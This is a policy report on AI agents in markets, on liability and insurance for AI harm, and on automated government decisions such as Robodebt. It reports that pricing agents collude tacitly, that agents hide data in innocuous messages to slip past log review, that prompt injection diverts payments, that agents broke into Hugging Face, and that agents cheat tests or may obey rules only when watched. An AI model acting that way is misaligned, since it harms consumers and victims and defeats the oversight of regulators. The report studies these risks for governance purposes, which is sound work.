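Markets that mixed models were not, on average, significantly less collusive than single-model markets, although the market with one agent from each company was. Gemini pushed prices up the most but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Penalizing the firm that led prices up would therefore miss the firms that profited most.

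*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Keppo, Li and colleagues, found that having more agents, and more diverse ones, can reduce the risk of collusion, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Lee's four-company market fits that finding, but the two-company markets suggest that a little variety may not be enough.

Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning turned down, so the ranking may not hold for frontier models. But greater ability does not seem to solve the problem, since Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning.

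How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every sale and competition normally drives prices down to about cost. Agents that chose a new price every round after reading the full history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when all the competing agents instead saw only summaries and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, once every 25 rounds.

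Most of the evidence from real markets concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. Petrol stations have few rivals and post their prices in public, so this kind of collusion may be unusually easy for them. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have since adopted generative AI pricing tools.

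### Buyers' agents that take the first offer

Buyers' agents have weaknesses of their own. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study them, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A typical customer wanted a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent had to find a suitable restaurant, ask about anything missing from its description, and pay. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

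U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. An order worth $20 that costs $11 scores 9 if nothing is missing, and −11 if the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none.

When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

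Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases and almost never accepting the third. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from sending offers faster than from improving its food. The platform could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers for a minute and then showing them in random order. An agent might still choose the first offer on the list, but no business could secure that position.

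Some businesses tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, false warnings about rivals, or prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but prompt injection often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. These models are now old, and unlike real fraudsters, the businesses did not learn from their failures.

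A platform and its sellers can exploit shopping agents without conspiring. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which the platform and sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in the agents. For example, a platform might learn to show expensive products first while sellers learn which descriptions agents prefer. Together, these practices would cost the customer more than either would alone.

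### When the other side has a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated for a week without asking the employees to approve anything. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

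Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The employees didn't notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results. The participants were volunteers from one company, and the only deals carried out came from the version in which everyone had Opus, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent.

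A superintelligent agent would have a much larger advantage. Suppose a seller would accept $1,400 for an oven and a buyer would pay up to $2,000. Equally good negotiators might settle on $1,700. If the seller's agent can work out the buyer's limit, it can ask for $1,990, and the buyer gains $10 instead of $300. A seller could download the open-weight model that a buyer's agent uses and rehearse the negotiation thousands of times. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to respond by having their agents negotiate more and more often, which would favour whoever could pay for the most computing power.

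Competition between sellers protects the buyer better than tougher negotiating. If a second seller offers the oven for $1,500, even an agent that negotiates poorly gets a good price, as long as it waits for that offer. Requiring sellers to post one price for everybody would also protect poor negotiators, but it would prevent discounts for people who can't afford the posted price.

Regulators usually learn about bad deals from complaints, and people who think they got a fair deal do not complain. A consumer authority could instead do what Anthropic did and send agents of different quality to buy the same goods. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a stronger measure, which is to count a person's consent only if they have a qualified AI adviser. Somebody would then have to set a minimum standard for buyers' agents and raise it whenever sellers' agents improved.

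### Crashes faster than people can react

On May 6, 2010, a fall in American share prices wiped out about $1 trillion within 15 minutes. Most of the fall reversed the same afternoon. A large automated sell order had hit the market when traders were already nervous. Hadfield and Koh write that automated trading probably made this "flash crash" worse. The automated traders that normally bought when others sold could bear only limited risk, so they couldn't buy all the shares being sold.

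The danger depends on how strongly agents respond to one another. Suppose a price falls by 1% and agents respond by selling, which pushes it down another 0.8 percentage points, then another 0.64, and so on. The total fall approaches 5%. If each fall is instead 1.2 times the one before, the total reaches 32% after ten more rounds, which take ten seconds at one round a second.

A circuit breaker halts trading when a price moves too far, which interrupts the cycle and gives people time to decide whether the new price makes sense. During the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in the Chicago futures market was enough for prices there to start recovering. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

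A pause in trading has to apply on all venues at once. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, so orders could go elsewhere. Shares trade on a limited number of licensed venues, which can agree to stop together. But agents that buy freight or cloud computing could deal privately on many websites, where no operator could see the whole price movement or halt it.

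The venues also need synchronized clocks, because circuit breakers measure how far a price moves within a set time and investigators have to establish which order came first. If two platforms' clocks differ by two seconds and agents react in a tenth of a second, the combined records could show 20 rounds of reactions before the event that caused them. For this reason, EU rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time.

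Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating the agents' economy from the human one. Agents could trade in their own currency, and people could oversee its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would spread more slowly. They admit that complete separation would make the agents useless. No single firm can create a partial separation, because each would gain from connecting its agents directly to ordinary markets while the others held back.

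### One purchase, step by step

A platform can't pause or ban an agent unless it can recognise it. Today's websites check for a person instead, for example by sending a code to the customer's phone, as Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025), in *Beyond the Sum*, point out. Hadfield and Koh, drawing on work by Chan and others, write that no system yet exists for identifying and registering agents. Suppose there were one, and a bakery's agent used it to buy a used oven:

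1. The agent shows the platform a digital credential with its own number and the model it runs on. The seller's agent does the same.
2. The platform looks up the number in a register and finds the bakery, which has accepted legal responsibility for the agent's purchases.
3. The bakery's owner has digitally signed a mandate that allows the agent to buy one oven for at most $2,000. The bank will refuse any payment outside those terms.
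4. The two agents agree on $1,850. The platform records their offers, the final terms and the time of each message.
5. The bank holds the money until the oven arrives. If it is the wrong oven, the bank returns the money and the seller collects the oven.

Parts of the infrastructure for trade between AI agents already exist. Google's payment protocol for agents uses signed mandates, and more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop it, according to Bansal and colleagues.

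The second step is legally the hardest. Hadfield and Koh note that the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and usually binds them only to what their agent had authority to do. Those rules suit an agent told to "buy one oven" but not one told to "go make $1 million". One alternative is to make the agent a legal person, like a company, with assets that a court could seize. Either way, a fraudster could register an agent to a company with an empty bank account, so registration would have to require proof of money or insurance as well as a name.

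Spending limits have to apply to the owner as well as the agent. If a bakery's agent can make 50 copies of itself and each may spend $2,000, the bakery could owe $100,000. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their histories, which is a good reason for the platform to keep the records. They also doubt that a permanent record is always best, since one accidental breach could then exclude an agent for good.

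A purchase becomes harder to reverse once the seller spends the money. The seller's agent might spend the $1,850 on another oven a second later, and that supplier's agent might spend it on steel. Undoing the first sale would then leave somebody with a loss or require undoing all three. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but they had complete records of those trades and acted the same day. Holding the payment avoids the problem, but if banks held every payment for two days, a firm with sales of $1 million a day would always have $2 million it couldn't yet spend.

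### What competition law can reach

Competition law can deal with agents that carry out an agreement between people. In his May 14, 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, the US Justice Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, described two competitors that feed confidential data into the same pricing model and follow its recommendations. Prosecutors could treat this as an agreement if each competitor understood that its data would shape the other's prices. Glad places the intent in the human decision to contribute to such a system and rely on it.

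Under a settlement with the department, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, has since November 2025 been allowed to use only rental data that is at least a year old, and a court-appointed monitor oversees it. Courts disagree about similar software. A court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing case against Yardi to proceed, while others dismissed two cases about hotels, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another.

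The US Department of Justice considered criminal charges over housing managers' use of pricing algorithms but brought a civil case instead, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*. The department has not yet shown that criminal law covers such use.

The agents in Lee's experiment would probably escape this approach because they saw only public prices and shared no secrets. A firm that chose a model because it was known to keep prices high would have intended high prices, but it would not have made an agreement with its rivals, and American law requires what Glad calls "a meeting of the minds".

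British law has a similar limit, but the CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy the harm from coordinated prices without proving that the firms reached any understanding. This looks like the best existing tool against collusion between agents, but it is slow. A market investigation normally takes more than a year, while agents can settle on a high price within a few dozen rounds.

Consumer law is simpler to apply because it doesn't depend on an agreement. CMA guidance from March 2026 confirms that consumer law covers agents' conduct in the same way as people's, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). Firms are responsible even for agents that another company supplies, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, so a shop would still be responsible if such an agent lied about an oven.

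Agents leave more evidence than people do. Glad points out that every query to a pricing model leaves a log and every changed setting has a timestamp. But the CMA cites experiments in which agents told not to share sensitive information hid it in a message about the weather that would look harmless to anyone reading the log.

The CMA suggests that firms consider explicitly instructing their pricing agents not to collude, but there is evidence that this may not work. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, with 90 runs under each set of rules, in which telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Bichler and colleagues likewise conclude that auditors must examine more than an agent's instructions and underlying model.

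An authority could instead test the finished agent in a simulated market to see what prices it reaches. A simulation has a known competitive price, such as Lee's 1.33. In a real market, the authority would have to work out whether a high price came from collusion or from higher costs. It would also have to decide how much to restrict, since firms may lawfully watch and match their rivals' public prices.

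Limiting what sellers' agents can see might work better than telling them how to behave, because the high prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments came from agents that read their rivals' full price histories. But buyers' agents need those prices to compare offers, and a seller could collect a rival's prices by sending a shopping agent to its website.

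## Liability and insurance for harm caused by AI

If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer that trained the model, the company that deployed the agent, or whoever gave it the task. Liability law determines which of them pays and on what conditions. It also gives firms that expect to pay for harm a reason to prevent it.

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate", according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026).

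### Fault and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, which lawyers usually call negligence, a victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes apply a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. If a precaution costs B, and skipping it creates a probability p of a loss L, the defendant was negligent if

B < p · L

A firm that skips a $40 check which would have prevented an average loss of $100 fails this test.

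Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, and having been careful is no defence. If a $40 check would prevent $100 of harm, the firm would buy it without being told to, or find a $15 one that nobody outside the firm had thought of, because it would otherwise pay the $100 itself. The regulator doesn't need to know the right precaution, whereas in a negligence case somebody has to show a judge which precaution was missing.

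American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote a model bill that would treat the most powerful AI systems the same way. The institute argues that these systems carry a high risk of grave harm, that reasonable care cannot remove this risk, and that only a few companies profit from it.

The best case against strict liability comes from Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, who argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence takes better account of benefits to outsiders. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million, gives other people $50 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, and causes $20 million of expected harm despite reasonable care. Releasing it would gain society $40 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10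 million, so it would keep the model off the market. Under negligence, the developer would release it, because a developer that took reasonable care isn't liable for the harm.

A legislature could limit strict liability to the worst harms. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that strict liability should cover serious physical injury and death linked to AI cyber incidents (LaCasse, 2026, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). This seems a sensible compromise, since outside benefits are unlikely to outweigh a large number of deaths.

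### Harm that nobody foresaw

About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if no person intended the attack. The Next Web reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for and leave nobody legally responsible.

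A negligence claim doesn't require intent, so the victim could argue that the developer built the test environment carelessly. But the company holds the evidence about design, training and safety choices, as the Future of Life Institute points out, and even its engineers may be unable to explain why the model acted as it did. The company could also argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen such behaviour. This defence could get stronger as systems become more capable, because a superintelligent agent would find methods that nobody had imagined. However, courts often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and after the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that a break-in by its agents was unforeseeable.

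Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model's behavior closely resembled a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would similarly allow an inference that a design defect caused the harm, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

### A $10 billion disaster and a $1 billion firm

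Even strict liability cannot make a firm pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm's expected payment is only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If a $4 million safety measure would halve the risk, it would save society $5 million but the firm only $500,000, so the firm would decline it.

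The leading developers are worth far more than $1 billion, but the same problem arises when a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion in harm. The main remedies change the smaller firm's position as follows:

| Arrangement | Firm's expected cost per year | Money for victims of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $10 billion | At least $10 million | $10 billion |
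| Punitive damages of $900 million per near miss | $10 million | $1 billion at most |
| Government pays whatever the firm cannot | $1 million | $10 billion |
| The same, with a $9 million annual fee | $10 million | $10 billion |

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report by the research institute LawAI, recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. In the example, an insurer would have to charge the firm at least $10 million a year. If the insurer took $5 million off the premium for adopting the $4 million safety measure, the firm would adopt it. But the insurer would need to know whether the firm had adopted the measure and how well it worked. If every firm paid the same premium regardless of its safety measures, insurance would remove even the weak incentive that liability provides.

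Insurers would also find the risk difficult to price, because nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-100 risk. A 1-in-100 risk would justify a premium of $100 million. Insurers also depend on losses being mostly unrelated, but if 20 insured firms use the same model, one fault could produce 20 claims at once. Lawmakers could require only $2 billion of cover, which would be easier to buy, but victims could then recover at most $3 billion, including the firm's own assets.

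Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as a punishment, could make firms pay for their risks before a disaster happens. Weil and LawAI favour expanding them for uninsurable catastrophic risks. Suppose the firm has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a near miss, such as an agent that breaks into a power company and does $5 million of damage before somebody stops it. A punitive award of $900 million for the near miss would add $9 million a year to the firm's expected payments, which closes the gap.

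That award is 180 times the damage, though, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. An award of nine times the damage, or $45 million, would add only $450,000 to the expected payments. If near misses happened once every ten years, an award of $90 million would be enough. Punitive damages therefore suit risks that produce frequent near misses, and a capable system that hid its misalignment might produce none. Such awards also give firms a strong reason to conceal near misses.

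Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plant operators now buy $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, all operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that.

If ten AI developers each promised $1 billion in the same way, they could compensate the victims of the $10 billion disaster in full. Each firm would still expect to pay only $1 million a year for its own accidents, but its rivals would together expect to pay $9 million a year for them, so they would have good reason to watch it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded a body that inspects their plants. AI companies might need an exemption from antitrust law to cooperate this closely, and LaCasse quotes Senator Josh Hawley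 firmly rejecting one.

If the government pays for the harm instead, the other firms have no reason to monitor anyone. The government could charge each firm a fee based on its risk, but officials would then have to estimate that risk themselves.

### Europe's new directive and America's draft laws

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, regardless of fault (Covington, 2025). It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Victims can claim for psychological harm as well as physical injury. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, according to Reed Smith. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

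The EU's Product Liability Directive has two large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover losses from an attack. Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence could cover the most serious failures of a model that nobody fully understands.

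In 2022 the Commission proposed a second EU law to help victims who still had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies harmed by someone else's AI therefore still depend mostly on 27 sets of national rules.

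In the United States, state law governs most claims. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, which determines whether product liability law applies to it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot had allegedly contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeals ruling to guide other courts.

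Members of Congress have proposed very different answers:

- The AI LEAD Act would prescribe no safety steps and rely on lawsuits instead. The Senate Judiciary Committee says that federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of victims could all sue.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law. 葉 reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and had not installed reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable for knowingly reckless use.
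- Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from 2025, would keep doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for checking the AI tools they use, while developers would have to publish model specifications, according to PYMNTS.

The RISE Act puts responsibility on the person who can judge the AI's advice, such as a doctor, but a doctor can do very little about a flaw in the model. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing further liability bills, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), so developers may face stricter proposals from January.

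### What insurers are willing to cover

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it, and many are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August. No "admitted" product, meaning one sold under the full supervision of state insurance regulators, was available to replace the lost cover.

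Lucas found in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) that AI exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked their policies. Rosanes reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) that other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over who pays.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools through the start-up Armilla. But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

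It makes sense for insurers to exclude a risk they can't price. But the cost often falls on small deployers, because developers use contracts to pass liability on to them, as the Future of Life Institute notes. A small clinic might then have no claim against the developer, no insurance and too little money to compensate a patient.

### Agents that obey the law

A developer could also prevent some of this harm by designing agents to obey the law, as Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, including Ramakrishnan, proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025). *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. O'Keefe and his co-authors start from the law on people who act for others, which assumes that such people must obey the law themselves. An employee whose manager orders them to dump chemicals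 in a river might refuse for fear of prison. If obedient software replaces that employee, the company loses a check on its conduct.

Unlike liability, this would work even if the agent's owner were bankrupt. But an agent can obey every existing law and still do harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at superhuman speed or scale. For example, pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement may comply fully with competition law.

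Agents would also have to decide how likely an action must be to break the law before they refuse it. A threshold of 1% would make them turn down a lot of lawful business, but a threshold of 50% would let them break the law often. It is also unclear whether developers can make agents obey reliably, since even the best model in Gray Swan's tests sometimes cheated. An agent might also obey only when it expected someone to check.

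### Whether an AI system could be a legal person

An employer is automatically liable for harm an employee causes only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. Software has no legal duties today, so it cannot commit a legal wrong, and its owner cannot be held liable in the same way. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* therefore presents duties for the agent as a way to make its owner liable.

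Legal personhood would also let the system own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, as a company can. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that giving AI systems property and contract rights could make people safer, because a misaligned system would then gain more from trading with people than from fighting them.

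The main objection is that legal personhood for AI agents could shield their owners from liability. Suppose an owner sets up an agent as a legal person with $10,000. The agent earns $200,000 a year, immediately passes it all to the owner, and then causes $5 million of harm. The victims get $10,000 and the owner keeps the profits. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of this kind of abuse in 2017. A law could make the owner pay the rest, but then personhood would add little for the victims.

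The Future of Life Institute's bill states that AI models cannot bear legal responsibility, and attributes every catastrophic harm they cause to the people who designed, trained and released them. This approach is convincing for current models, whose developers are easy to identify. It would be harder to apply to an agent that had supported and copied itself for years after its owner disappeared.

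### Harm that no payment can repair

A firm worth $1 billion loses the same amount whether its disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion, so liability gives it no reason to keep a $10 billion disaster from growing. An emergency shutdown might contain the damage. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Developers would have to pay for this capability even if it didn't reduce their own expected losses.

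Damages cannot restore lives lost in a catastrophe, and a large enough one might leave no court to award them. Suing beforehand is also unlikely to work. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are doubtful, and US federal courts normally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, because it discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A test that reveals a danger also creates a document that a victim's lawyer could show to a jury. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks before anyone gets hurt. If the law requires testing, developers can't protect themselves by not testing.

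## Use by governments, courts and public agencies

Public bodies owe people more than firms do because the state can take people's money or freedom without their agreement, and because people who distrust a tax office's AI system can't choose another office, as they often could with a bank. An agency that refuses a disability benefit generally has to give reasons, allow an appeal, treat similar claimants alike, and have an official who answers for the decision.

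Legal protections for people affected by official decisions vary by country. The US Supreme Court held in 1970 that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects, though national law can authorise them if it adds safeguards.

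### From drafting to deciding

If an official reads a claimant's file, decides to refuse a benefit and has AI draft the letter, the decision is still the official's. The main danger is that the letter gives a plausible reason that wasn't the official's real one, so the claimant appeals on the wrong grounds. The official can prevent this by reading the letter before sending it.

The official's role is weaker if AI reads the file first and recommends a refusal. Suppose agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a 20-minute written explanation. An official who handles 40 files a day and disagrees with a quarter of the recommendations would spend more than three hours on explanations. The official is still formally responsible but has a strong reason to agree. European judges have started to look at what happens in practice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can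 itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

When AI decides alone, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case. If a system wrongly refuses a benefit to 10,000 people, and 5% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 9,600 people still go without it.

Automation could make treatment more equal, because a fixed program gives the same answer to the same facts, while two officials may decide the same claim differently. But a program also repeats its mistakes for everyone, whereas a prejudiced official harms only the people on one caseload. Language models are less consistent than fixed programs because their answers can depend on how well the claimant writes.

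### Time saved and advice followed

The gains governments have measured so far come mostly from drafting and similar office work. In 2025 Britain's Government Digital Service published the results of a three-month trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a Pennsylvania pilot whose results were published the same year, 175 state employees reported saving 95 minutes on days when they used ChatGPT.

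Both figures are the employees' own estimates. Britain's Department for Business and Trade also watched people do set tasks with and without the Microsoft assistant. People using it summarised reports faster and better, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made it more productive. Current models are much better than those in the trials, so the gains are probably larger now. We can't tell from these results whether more claimants would get the right decision, which matters more than how quickly officials write emails.

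Many people worry that officials will simply do what a computer recommends. Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a machine despite warning signs. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary.

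The evidence of deference here is weaker than the usual warnings suggest, but the participants judged invented cases and hadn't spent months working with a system that was nearly always right. An official whose system is right 99 times out of 100 gets little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. A warning doesn't help a judge much, because the judge can't tell from it whether the score is too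 high or too low for a particular defendant.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to claim back social security payments. Its program averaged a person's income over a period and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no income, averaging gave A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so an honest report of no income looked false. Recipients then had to explain the difference, and those who didn't owed a debt.

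In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) called Australia's Robodebt program "a fiasco in public administration". The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It continued even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging and lawyers had advised that it was unlawful. Appeals helped the people who brought them, but everyone else kept receiving the same demands. The right of appeal would have protected far more people if a tribunal ruling had forced the government to correct the program.

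After a robodebt settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, Australia's Federal Court approved another of A$475 million in June 2026. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS, so the average payment would be roughly A$3,500 after the litigation funder's commission. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments to people who want an individual assessment, about 13 years after the scheme began.

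Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide who had committed unemployment fraud, and it wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged that 93% of the findings no person had reviewed were wrong. When the agency later checked 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong. Involving people helped, but they still let through almost 10,000 false accusations.

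The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement for people whose wages, tax refunds and other assets the state had seized without due process. According to the AI Incident Database, only about 8,100 people were eligible because the settlement covered seizures on or after March 9, 2015.

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score the risk that an application for childcare benefits was wrong, and one of the risk factors was nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*. The model only recommended whom to check. Officials made the decisions, and they read the law so strictly that a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake.

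Dutch parents caught up in the childcare benefits scandal could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld decisions against them. The head of the data protection authority accused the court of discrimination, as reported in DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of data on dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

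Putting this right has cost far more than the fine. In answers to parliament's finance committee (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026), the Dutch government reported 43,753 recognised victims and about €6.9 billion of spending by the end of 2025. It expects to need up to €11.6 billion. A quick first check had missed 14,805 of the victims, about a third. Courts had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed the date in 14,083 cases. By mid-2026 the government was also answering questions about whether it had paid some people too much.

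The Netherlands still uses data to look for fraud. In May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop profiling citizens on a large scale, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### What simple systems can teach about capable ones

None of these programs was intelligent by today's standards. Anybody who worked through one Robodebt case by hand could have found the error. The governments failed because they made citizens disprove the computer's findings, ignored people who objected and started collecting money before anyone had checked. A better model would fix none of these failures and might make them worse, because officials would have more reason to trust its output.

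A modern AI system could avoid the original mistake by requesting payslips, finding that somebody had worked for only half the year, and dropping the claim. If governments had used such systems with proper appeals, far fewer people would have suffered.

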